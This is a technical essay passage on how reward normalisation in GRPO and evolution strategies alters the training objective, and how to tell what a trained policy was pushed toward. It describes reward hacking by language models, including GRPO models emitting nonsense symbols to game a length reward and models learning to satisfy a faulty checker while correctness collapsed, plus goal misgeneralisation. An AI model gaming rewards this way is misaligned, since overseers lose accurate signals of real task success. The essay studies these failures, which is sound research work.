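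Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which objective results. (Recht is one of the three authors of ARS.) Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Without scaling, the average update for that question is $\nabla p$. In a large group the standard deviation of the rewards is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it gives

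$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

For a single question this changes nothing important, because $\arcsin\sqrt p$ increases with $p$. With many questions, GRPO increases the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average of $p$, and the two averages can rank models differently. Suppose one model answers two questions correctly with probabilities 0.10 and 0.60, and another with probabilities 0.01 and 0.72. The second model has the higher average accuracy (0.365 versus 0.35), but the first has the higher GRPO objective (1.21 versus 1.11).

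Other ways of weighting answers produce other transformations of $p$. The last four columns give the weight of a small change in $p$, relative to the same change at $p=0.5$:

| Method | Objective for each question | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Learning only from correct answers, averaged | $\log p$ | 50 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
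| GRPO with variance in place of standard deviation | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 25 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 25 |

GRPO thus gives a question with $p=0.01$ about five times the weight of one with $p=0.5$, and it upweights very easy questions in the same way.

This doesn't mean that questions with success probabilities near 0 or 1 dominate training, because a change in the model's parameters usually moves those probabilities much less than one near 0.5. If $p$ is a logistic function of an underlying score, the gradient with respect to that score under raw rewards is about 25 times as large at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0.01$. GRPO reduces this ratio to about 5.

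The factor of five also requires a very large group. At $p=0.01$, the answers in a group are often all wrong, in which case every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing. With a negligible stabilising constant in the denominator, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives a factor of only 1.4 for a group of 8 answers and 3.4 for a group of 64.

Davis and Recht note that if a model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, all these objectives have the same maximum. The choice of objective matters when the model has to do worse on one question to do better on another, and they consider its practical effects hard to guess. They see no reason to prefer any transformation of $p$ to $p$ itself.

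One experiment suggests that the transformation can matter. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, which introduced EGGROLL, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, using either single-answer accuracy or pass@4, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of four answers is correct. If $p$ is the probability that a single answer is correct, the expected pass@4 score is $1-(1-p)^4$, so a small change in $p$ affects it about eight times as much at $p=0.01$ as at $p=0.5$. Training on pass@4 increased the number of different answers among the four, while training on single-answer accuracy reduced it toward one. The researchers chose the pass@4 objective explicitly, whereas in GRPO the change in objective is a by-product of normalising.

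### One scale for the whole population

ES for language models also standardises rewards, but usually across the population of perturbed models, each of which receives a single reward. GRPO instead standardises the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) presents both formulas together.

How dividing by the spread of returns affects the objective depends on whether each reward is already an average over questions. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) uses each perturbed model's accuracy on a batch of questions as its reward, then standardises these rewards. All questions in the batch share one divisor, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same on a hard question as on an easy one.

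EGGROLL's procedure for reasoning tasks looks closer to GRPO. It subtracts the population's mean score from each model's score on each question, divides, and then averages over the questions. But it divides by one global spread $\bar\sigma$ for all of them. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on question $j$ and $\mu_j$ the population's mean on that question, the weight of model $i$ is

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}-\mu_j}{\bar\sigma}=\frac{(\text{accuracy of model }i)-(\text{average accuracy})}{\bar\sigma}.$$

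This is centred accuracy on a different scale, so the objective is still average accuracy, apart from the effects of EGGROLL's unusual perturbations. Replacing $\bar\sigma$ with a separate $\sigma_j$ for each question would be a tiny change in the code, but in a large population it would bring back the $\arcsin\sqrt p$ objective, with $p$ now the success rate of the perturbed models.

A milder reweighting remains if each iteration uses a new batch, because batches on which the models differ a lot get a larger divisor. This can happen in *ESSAM*, which trains on small shuffled batches. It can't happen in an earlier ES experiment that *ESSAM* describes, which used the same 200 training examples, all together, in every iteration.

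Like ranking, standardising keeps the steps about equally long even when the rewards hardly differ. Most of the movement is noise, which Hoy and colleagues describe as a random walk in directions that barely affect the task. After $T$ iterations with $d$ parameters and a population of $n$, the walk ends up about $\alpha\sqrt{dT/n}$ from its starting point. For their model of 4 billion parameters, with $\alpha=0.00075$ and $n=30$, this gives about 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, compared with 1.0 and 1.8 for GRPO at the same stages of training.

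A random walk of this kind doesn't change the objective, because it happens where the objective is nearly flat. But the training reward doesn't constrain the walk's other effects on the model. After training on four tasks in turn, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, ES gained about two points and GRPO lost about one.

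### When standardising leaves only the order

As with a single pair in ARS, standardising two unequal numbers leaves only their order. The larger number becomes +1 and the smaller −1, whether they were 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.9 and 0.1. (With the version of the standard deviation that divides by $n-1$, the results are ±0.71.)

Cho and Han show that this can ruin training. Their smallest standardised population has two antithetic pairs of perturbed models, and they standardise the two differences within pairs. Suppose that, in a batch of 16 questions, the positively perturbed model answers four more questions correctly than its opposite in the first pair, and one more in the second. The differences are 0.25 and 0.0625, which become +1 and −1 after standardisation. The update therefore moves against the second positive perturbation even though it did better than its opposite. ARS doesn't subtract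 the mean difference, so it would keep both differences positive.

They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TREC, a question classification task. Each run lasted 200 iterations, with three seeds per setting. With standardising, accuracy collapsed toward zero for every model on both tasks. With raw differences, accuracy improved in every case except the smallest model on GSM8K, where it held steady. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on GSM8K from about 47% before training to about 55%.

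Cho and Han attribute the collapse to the loss of magnitude. When the perturbed models do almost equally well, the raw differences shrink and so do the steps, while standardised steps keep their full length. Ties are too rare to explain the collapse. Accuracy on 16 questions is coarse, so the two models in a pair often tie, but an iteration gives nothing to learn from only if both pairs tie. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Cho and Han measured ties in about 19% of pairs, so both pairs would tie in under 4% of iterations.

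The experiment doesn't fully separate that explanation from step size, because both kinds of run used the same learning rate. Under Cho and Han's model of ties, a typical raw difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is about 0.13, so the standardised steps were five to eight times as long as the raw ones from the start. A standardised run with a learning rate lowered to offset this would show how much of the collapse came from overlong steps. Cho and Han also propose a minimum value for the divisor, which would let the steps shrink when differences are tiny, but they haven't tested it. They don't claim that two pairs are always enough with raw differences.

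### Signs alone

One variant of EGGROLL ignores the size of score differences at any population size. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic. Each perturbed model's score is the log-likelihood it assigns to the next character of a text. Each antithetic pair gets a weight of +1, 0 or −1, depending only on which of its two models scored higher.

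If all pairs read the same text and $\sigma$ is small, this is fairly innocent, because the average update still points along the gradient of the score. But in the main experiment a population of up to about a million models shared 16 passages, so each pair apparently read only one of them. Taking the sign before combining the passages works like a separate scale for each question. For small $\sigma$, the average update is proportional to

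$$\sum_{q}\frac{g_q}{\lVert g_q\rVert},$$

where $g_q$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood of passage $q$. Every passage pulls equally hard, whether the model has much to gain on it or very little. If a small change in one parameter raises the score of one passage by 100 and lowers the scores of nine others by 1 each, the total favours the change, but nine tenths of the pairs that vary only this parameter vote against it. A sum of unit gradients need not be parallel to the gradient of any fixed function.

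The variant discards magnitudes a second time when it updates the parameters, which are integers from −127 to 127. It adds up the weighted perturbations for each parameter and moves the parameter by one unit only if the total exceeds a threshold. This step distorts the update direction less than the first. When noise dominates the totals, doubling a parameter's signal about doubles the difference between its probabilities of moving the right way and the wrong way, so the average step stays roughly proportional to the signal.

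With the largest population, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte but used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as a transformer trained by ordinary gradient descent on batches of the same size, which reached 3.58. Signs alone can therefore train a small language model. The two models differ in architecture, arithmetic and computing time as well as training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much discarding the magnitudes affects test loss.

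## How can one tell which objective a trained agent was pushed toward?

Someone with a finished policy and a description of its training may want to know what these alterations pushed the policy toward. This question is about the training updates, but it is easy to confuse with two others: which rewards the finished policy scores well on, and what the agent pursues, if anything.

The answers can differ, as they do for the Humanoid policy that stands still for 1,000 steps. Its training updates favoured a higher return, which combined forward progress, penalties and a survival bonus. The policy scores close to the maximum on a reward for staying upright, but on the benchmark's full reward it scores far below the 11,600 that ARS reached. A linear policy is just a matrix that turns observations into torques, so it contains no estimate of reward to maximize.

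A high score on a reward doesn't show that the agent was trained on it. ARS's best Humanoid policy scored very well on a reward that includes the survival bonus, although the search never received that bonus.

### Reward and the agent's own goal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that an agent trained with a reward has that reward as its goal. In policy gradient training, the reward sets how strongly an update reinforces the computation behind an action. Training therefore produces a network whose behaviour earned reward, but the network need not represent reward or seek it. The argument extends easily to ES, where the return goes only to the program that averages the perturbations, not to the policy.

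In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns something other than what it was rewarded for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that gives reward for reaching a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, agents often ran past it to the end. The updates had favoured getting the coin, and the agents did get it as long as it stayed in its usual place.

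One reply to Turner is that an agent that plans, by predicting the reward of several courses of action and picking the best one, does optimise predicted reward. Turner limits the argument to methods that lack such a model. Another reply is that training may select for reward-seeking. An agent that understood how the program scored it, and tried to score well, would do well on every training task, so training might favour it over agents with cruder habits. Turner's argument shows that this isn't automatic, but doesn't rule it out.

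The CoinRun test also doesn't establish which goal the agent learned. An agent that pursues the end of the level and one that simply runs right would behave the same way in this test. Telling them apart requires testing on new levels or examining the network's internals. A log of returns and updates can't distinguish them, though it can help answer the narrower question of what the updates favoured.

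### Checking the updates

The most direct check takes one population and computes its update twice, once with raw returns and once with the transformed ones. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two sets of weights, with their means subtracted. If there are many more parameters than policies, the perturbations are nearly perpendicular to each other, and the angle between the two updates satisfies

$$\cos\angle\approx\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

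The cosine of the angle between the raw-return update and the rank-based update is the correlation between their weights, so one can compute it from the returns alone. Linear ranks turn the update by about 12 degrees for a large population with normally distributed returns, and by about 80 degrees for the population in which 99 policies fell early and one stood still.

The angle between two single updates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of each update is noise. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate the amount of noise for standardised returns on a linear slope. With step size $\alpha$, $d$ parameters and a population of $N$, the update moves an average distance $\alpha$ along the gradient and about $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$ at right angles to it. This sideways movement is one step of the random walk that Hoy and colleagues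 described. For 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, it is about 15,000 times as large as the movement along the gradient. Two separate populations would therefore give almost perpendicular updates even under the same scoring rule. Using one population for both rules avoids this, but the angle then mainly reflects how the rules weight the same noise. The rules' average updates could still point the same way when the single updates are 80 degrees apart, or different ways when they are 12 degrees apart.

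Comparing averages requires holding the parameters fixed and drawing many perturbations. It helps to choose a direction in advance, such as the line from the current policy to one that stands still. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the average component along that line lies between −1 and 1, and 10,000 perturbations determine it to within about 0.01. This can show that ranks push the policy toward standing still while raw returns push it away. The result holds only for that policy and direction, and linear ranks may not correspond to any fixed function that would extend it to other policies.

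A second approach is to retrain with one alteration removed. Dailey and colleagues did this with the averaging step in ES while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, on small Sudoku puzzles. In one run, they replaced the weighted average with the best of 30 perturbations, shrunk to the length of a normal update. The model still improved, but less than with the full average. Runs with much smaller perturbations also made less progress. These comparisons show how well each version optimizes its objective, but they don't identify that objective. An alteration can also change the final policy just by changing step lengths or noise, and its effect may depend on the other alterations, as the effect of the survival bonus seems to depend on discounting.

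Restarting training from the altered run's final policy can partly separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the path the search took. One run continues without the alteration, and a control run keeps it. A standing Humanoid that resumes without the bonus should soon leave its pose, because copies that lurch forward now outscore copies that stand. That would show that the two rewards push in different directions at that policy. If both runs stay where they are, the policy may be a local optimum of both objectives, and the alteration may only have determined how the search got there.

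### Scoring one policy under several rewards

An easier method is to score the policy under each reward that might have shaped it, preferably at several points in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), for example, trains language models with GRPO against a checker that accepts some wrong answers. In one setting, the checker's acceptance rate on test questions rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened with all five seeds. From a different starting model, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

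Because the two measures moved so far in opposite directions, the updates probably did not favour correctness. They may not have favoured acceptance itself either. The scores would fit equally well if the updates favoured something that rises with acceptance, such as the use of a phrase that makes the checker accept wrong answers.

This check can only distinguish rewards that disagree about the policies it scores. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a definition from earlier work by Skalse and others that makes this precise. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the training reward and $J^*(\pi)$ its expected return under the true one. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies with

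$$J(\pi)<J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi)>J^*(\pi').$$

The Humanoid rewards with and without the bonus are a hackable pair, because the bonus reverses the order of standing and falling. But a policy that walks the whole way scores high on both, so one couldn't tell from its scores which reward the search used. The definition of hackability doesn't depend on the algorithm, so switching from GRPO to ES can't make a hackable pair unhackable, although it may change which policies the search reaches.

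### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

The scoring check starts from a list of candidate rewards. One could instead try to infer the reward from behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove how uncertain the reward would remain even with unlimited data. They assume a known environment with finitely many states and discounted rewards.

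| What one observes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A policy that sometimes takes every optimal action | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Episodes from such a policy | The same, and most of the reward in states it never visits |
| The exact return of every possible episode | Potential-based shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards for unreachable transitions |
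| The order of all average returns, for every mixture of episodes | Potential-based shaping with equal potential at all starts; positive scaling; rewards for unreachable transitions |

A trained policy gives much less evidence about the objective than a training log does. For example, every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so optimal behaviour alone can't rule that reward out, and one has to exclude it by assumption. A log of raw returns narrows the possibilities a great deal, but it still can't reveal potential-based shaping, which has no effect on ES when every episode starts from the same state.

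A log of ranks is less informative than a log of returns. Skalse and colleagues note that knowing how individual episodes rank, without knowing their returns, isn't enough to find the best policy in a random environment, as the gambling policy example showed.

Skalse and colleagues' results also explain why an agent's behaviour in training may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an action leads to a left room or a right room with equal probability. A reward of 10 for the left room has the same average as a reward of 10 for the right room, so the two rewards give the action the same value and lead to the same policies. If the action always leads left in a new environment, the agent gets 10 under the first reward and nothing under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's transitions differ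 from those in training. In this example, one could tell the two rewards apart from the episode returns in training, but not from the trained policy.

Another problem with applying these results to an agent trained with ES is that the theorems about policies assume the policy is optimal or departs from optimality in a specified random way. The standing Humanoid fits neither assumption. Someone who took it to be optimal would conclude that its reward function gave little or no reward for forward motion, when in fact forward motion was rewarded and the search failed to find a policy that earned that reward.

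### The distance between two rewards

If both reward functions are available as code, one can compare them without any policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Gleave and others, introduced the EPIC distance for this purpose. EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

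Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently from fixed distributions. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The EPIC distance between two reward functions runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and others prove that it puts an upper bound on the return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. They also found that it predicted the returns of policies trained on learned rewards, even in environments that were not used to learn those rewards.

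EPIC ignores scale, constant shifts and shaping, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as changes that preserve the best policy. This can make EPIC misleading for a survival bonus. Adding $c$ to every reward changes the standard form by $c+\gamma c-c-\gamma c=0$, so the Humanoid rewards with and without the bonus have distance zero if one compares them only on steps where the robot is up.

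The distance between the rewards with and without the bonus shows a difference only if the comparison includes a fallen state that gives no reward from then on, and its size depends on how often that state is sampled. Suppose the standard form of the reward without the bonus has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to whether the robot has fallen, and $\gamma$ is close to 1. With a bonus of 5, the distance is 0.23 if 1% of the sampled states are falls and 0.56 if half of them are, even though the rewards and their best policies are the same in both cases.

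Because EPIC draws states and actions independently, it also evaluates rewards on transitions that may never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. No distance between rewards measures how ranks or smoothing affect the search.

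### Policies that withstand perturbation

Smoothing leaves a trace in the finished policy. For a smooth return and small $\sigma$, the smoothed objective is approximately

$$F_\sigma(\theta)\approx F(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial\theta_i^2}.$$

At a peak the second derivatives are negative, and a sharper peak loses more, even with raw returns and no bonus.

Lehman and colleagues based their finding about robust Humanoid policies on ten policies each from ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, all with a return near 6,000. They perturbed each policy 1,000 times, averaged each copy's return over 100 episodes, and divided the median copy's return by the original policy's. ES policies had the highest ratios when perturbed at the $\sigma$ of 0.02 used in their training, even when the genetic algorithm's policies were perturbed only at the much smaller 0.00224 used in theirs.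 Since the genetic algorithm also perturbs parameters, exposure to perturbation alone can't explain the result. The ES settings came from Salimans and colleagues, who also rank returns, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of smoothing from that of ranking as cleanly as the formula does.

This robustness can reduce performance. On an artificial landscape with a path that narrows as it rises, ES with $\sigma=0.12$ stopped partway because too many copies would have fallen off further along. Lehman and colleagues leave open whether policies that tolerate changes to their parameters also tolerate other disturbances, such as noise in the environment.

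*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the ES update and a finite-difference estimate, which subtracts $R(\theta)$ from each return, approach each other as the population grows. The proof keeps $\sigma$ fixed, so both estimates approach the gradient of the same smoothed objective. This doesn't contradict Lehman and colleagues, who were contrasting ES with finite differences that use tiny perturbations.

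ES can also settle in a region of parameter space where almost every perturbation lowers the score. In the Sudoku experiment, Dailey and colleagues found that partway through training, nearly all perturbed copies scored worse than the unperturbed model, but the unperturbed model kept improving. They saw the same on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and in a small image classifier.

The averaged update can improve the return even when every perturbed copy scores below the original. In a space with billions of dimensions, all perturbations have nearly the same length, so if the return curves equally in all directions, they all lose about the same amount to curvature. Suppose this loss is 10 points and the slope adds or subtracts an amount with a standard deviation of 2. The best of 30 copies then scores about 6 points below the original. Standardising the scores removes the common loss and leaves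 only the slope's effect. With Dailey and colleagues' settings, their formulas imply that the averaged update is about a tenth as long as a perturbation. It gains about 1 point from the slope and loses less than 0.1 to the curvature.

If perturbations lower the score by the same amount everywhere, they do not push the search toward robust policies, however large the drop. Smoothing changes the search direction only where sharpness varies, and even then the search can favor a more fragile policy if its unperturbed score is high enough. The Sudoku model became more fragile with training. At the start, perturbations of the size used in training hardly changed its average score. After 500 iterations, the perturbed copies scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model.

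### Reward hacking under ES

Dailey and colleagues took their version of ES from an earlier project that reported the first successful use of ES on all the parameters of large language models. The researchers on that project also claimed that ES is less prone to reward hacking than GRPO. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions briefly, with a reward that compared the length of the answer $y$ with that of the shortest correct answer $s$:

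$$R=-\big|\operatorname{len}(y)-\operatorname{len}(s)\big|.$$

GRPO sometimes hacked this reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. To prevent it, the researchers had to add a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. ES had no such penalty, and they saw no hacking from it. They ran each setting four times and reported rewards on a rescaled version of the formula:

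| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, $\sigma=0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
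| ES, $\sigma=0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

The averages leave out the models that hacked, and the researchers don't say how many there were. The two ES settings together gave eight runs without hacking, which would happen 17% of the time even if ES hacked in one run out of five. The evidence also comes from a single model and a single, very simple reward.

Searches with the same objective can take different paths and end at different answers. The reward here depends only on length, so three nonsense symbols earn exactly as much as "Red" when "Red" is the right answer, and a search can end at either.

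The researchers suggest two explanations, one about the objective and one about the path training takes. The first is that smoothing changes the objective, because a model that hacks the reward may have few neighbours in parameter space that also score well. The second is that GRPO explores by sampling tokens at random, so it has many chances to find a nonsense token that earns reward and then reinforce it. They present their wider account of why ES and reinforcement learning behave differently as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

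*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the smoothing explanation some support, though it does not use ES. It penalises large gradients, which steers training toward flat maxima, and argues that an imperfect reward, if it varies smoothly, tends to be more accurate there. The Sudoku result is a reason not to rely on this, because ES with the same $\sigma$ of 0.001 reached a model whose neighbours were much worse.

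One useful test would be to take a GRPO model that produces nonsense and continue training it with ES. If the model returns to real answers, the smoothed objective of ES probably disfavours the hack. If it keeps producing nonsense, ES probably avoided the hack earlier only because of where it started and how it explored. A checker that rewards wrong answers more than right ones would make a harder test, because the stated objective would then favour the hack.

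In a later comparison of ES and GRPO, Hoy and colleagues found that ES doesn't always keep the model closer to the original, as measured by KL divergence. After training on Countdown, the ES model had shifted by 0.21 on that task and the GRPO model by 0.38. But when they trained on several tasks in turn, training on mathematics shifted the ES model's chemistry answers by 0.62 and the GRPO model's by only 0.01. If ES avoided nonsense because it stayed close to the original model, it may not do so in other settings.

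They also averaged the parameters of the final ES and GRPO models in different proportions. The averaged models were about as accurate as a straight line between the two models' results would predict, or more accurate, even though the two methods had moved the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions. This is consistent with both methods reaching the same broad region of good solutions. It doesn't prove that the objectives are the same, because two different objectives can both be high across such a region.

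Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write the same expected reward for ES and GRPO but find that the two methods behave differently. They trained three models on school mathematics with matched amounts of computation. On average, GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more than ES did. But in 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO made the model less likely than before training to get at least one right answer in 16 tries, and also in 32. ES improved all three measures on average.

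GRPO's separate scaling for each question changes its objective by giving more weight to questions the model rarely gets right. That should help when the model has many tries, so the explanation more likely lies in the path that training took. In the run that Ba and colleagues tracked, GRPO's answers became much less varied during training, while the variety of the ES model's answers changed little.

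### When a search also chooses the reward

All these checks assume that someone chose the training reward and can say why. In the automated search of *Beyond Scripted Search*, a language model writes the candidate rewards as code. If $A$ is the fixed learning algorithm that trains a policy on each candidate, and $F$ is the separate score, such as the success rate, the search looks for

$$R^*=\arg\max_R F\big(A(R)\big).$$

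Training updates the policy according to the reward $R$, which was itself chosen according to $F$. A term may be in the final reward because it expresses part of the task, because it helped this algorithm learn, or because it was added along with another change that helped. Its presence doesn't show that anyone wanted the behaviour it rewards.

In the formula, the chosen reward also depends on $A$, including how long it trains. $A$ returns the best policy found during the run, so a reward could be chosen because it produces good walking early, even if longer training would produce a policy that stands still. A reward that suits ES may also work badly with PPO, as Pagliuca and colleagues found with hand-designed rewards.

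A reward can also win a search by luck. One logged search with an older method tried 128 candidates. If all 128 rewards were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would still score about 13 points above the average, and a new training run with the same reward would usually not reproduce that lead. Retraining the winner with fresh seeds is therefore a useful check before attributing its score to anything in the code.

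*Beyond Scripted Search* keeps records that help with the attribution: every candidate with its score, the training curve of each reward term, any error, and the language model's notes on what to try next. The language model has no tool that can run the scoring program or change the saved scores. This separation doesn't help if $F$ itself has a loophole, because the search will favour rewards that train the policy to use it. Detecting that takes a measure of the task that was not used to train the policy or to search for its reward.
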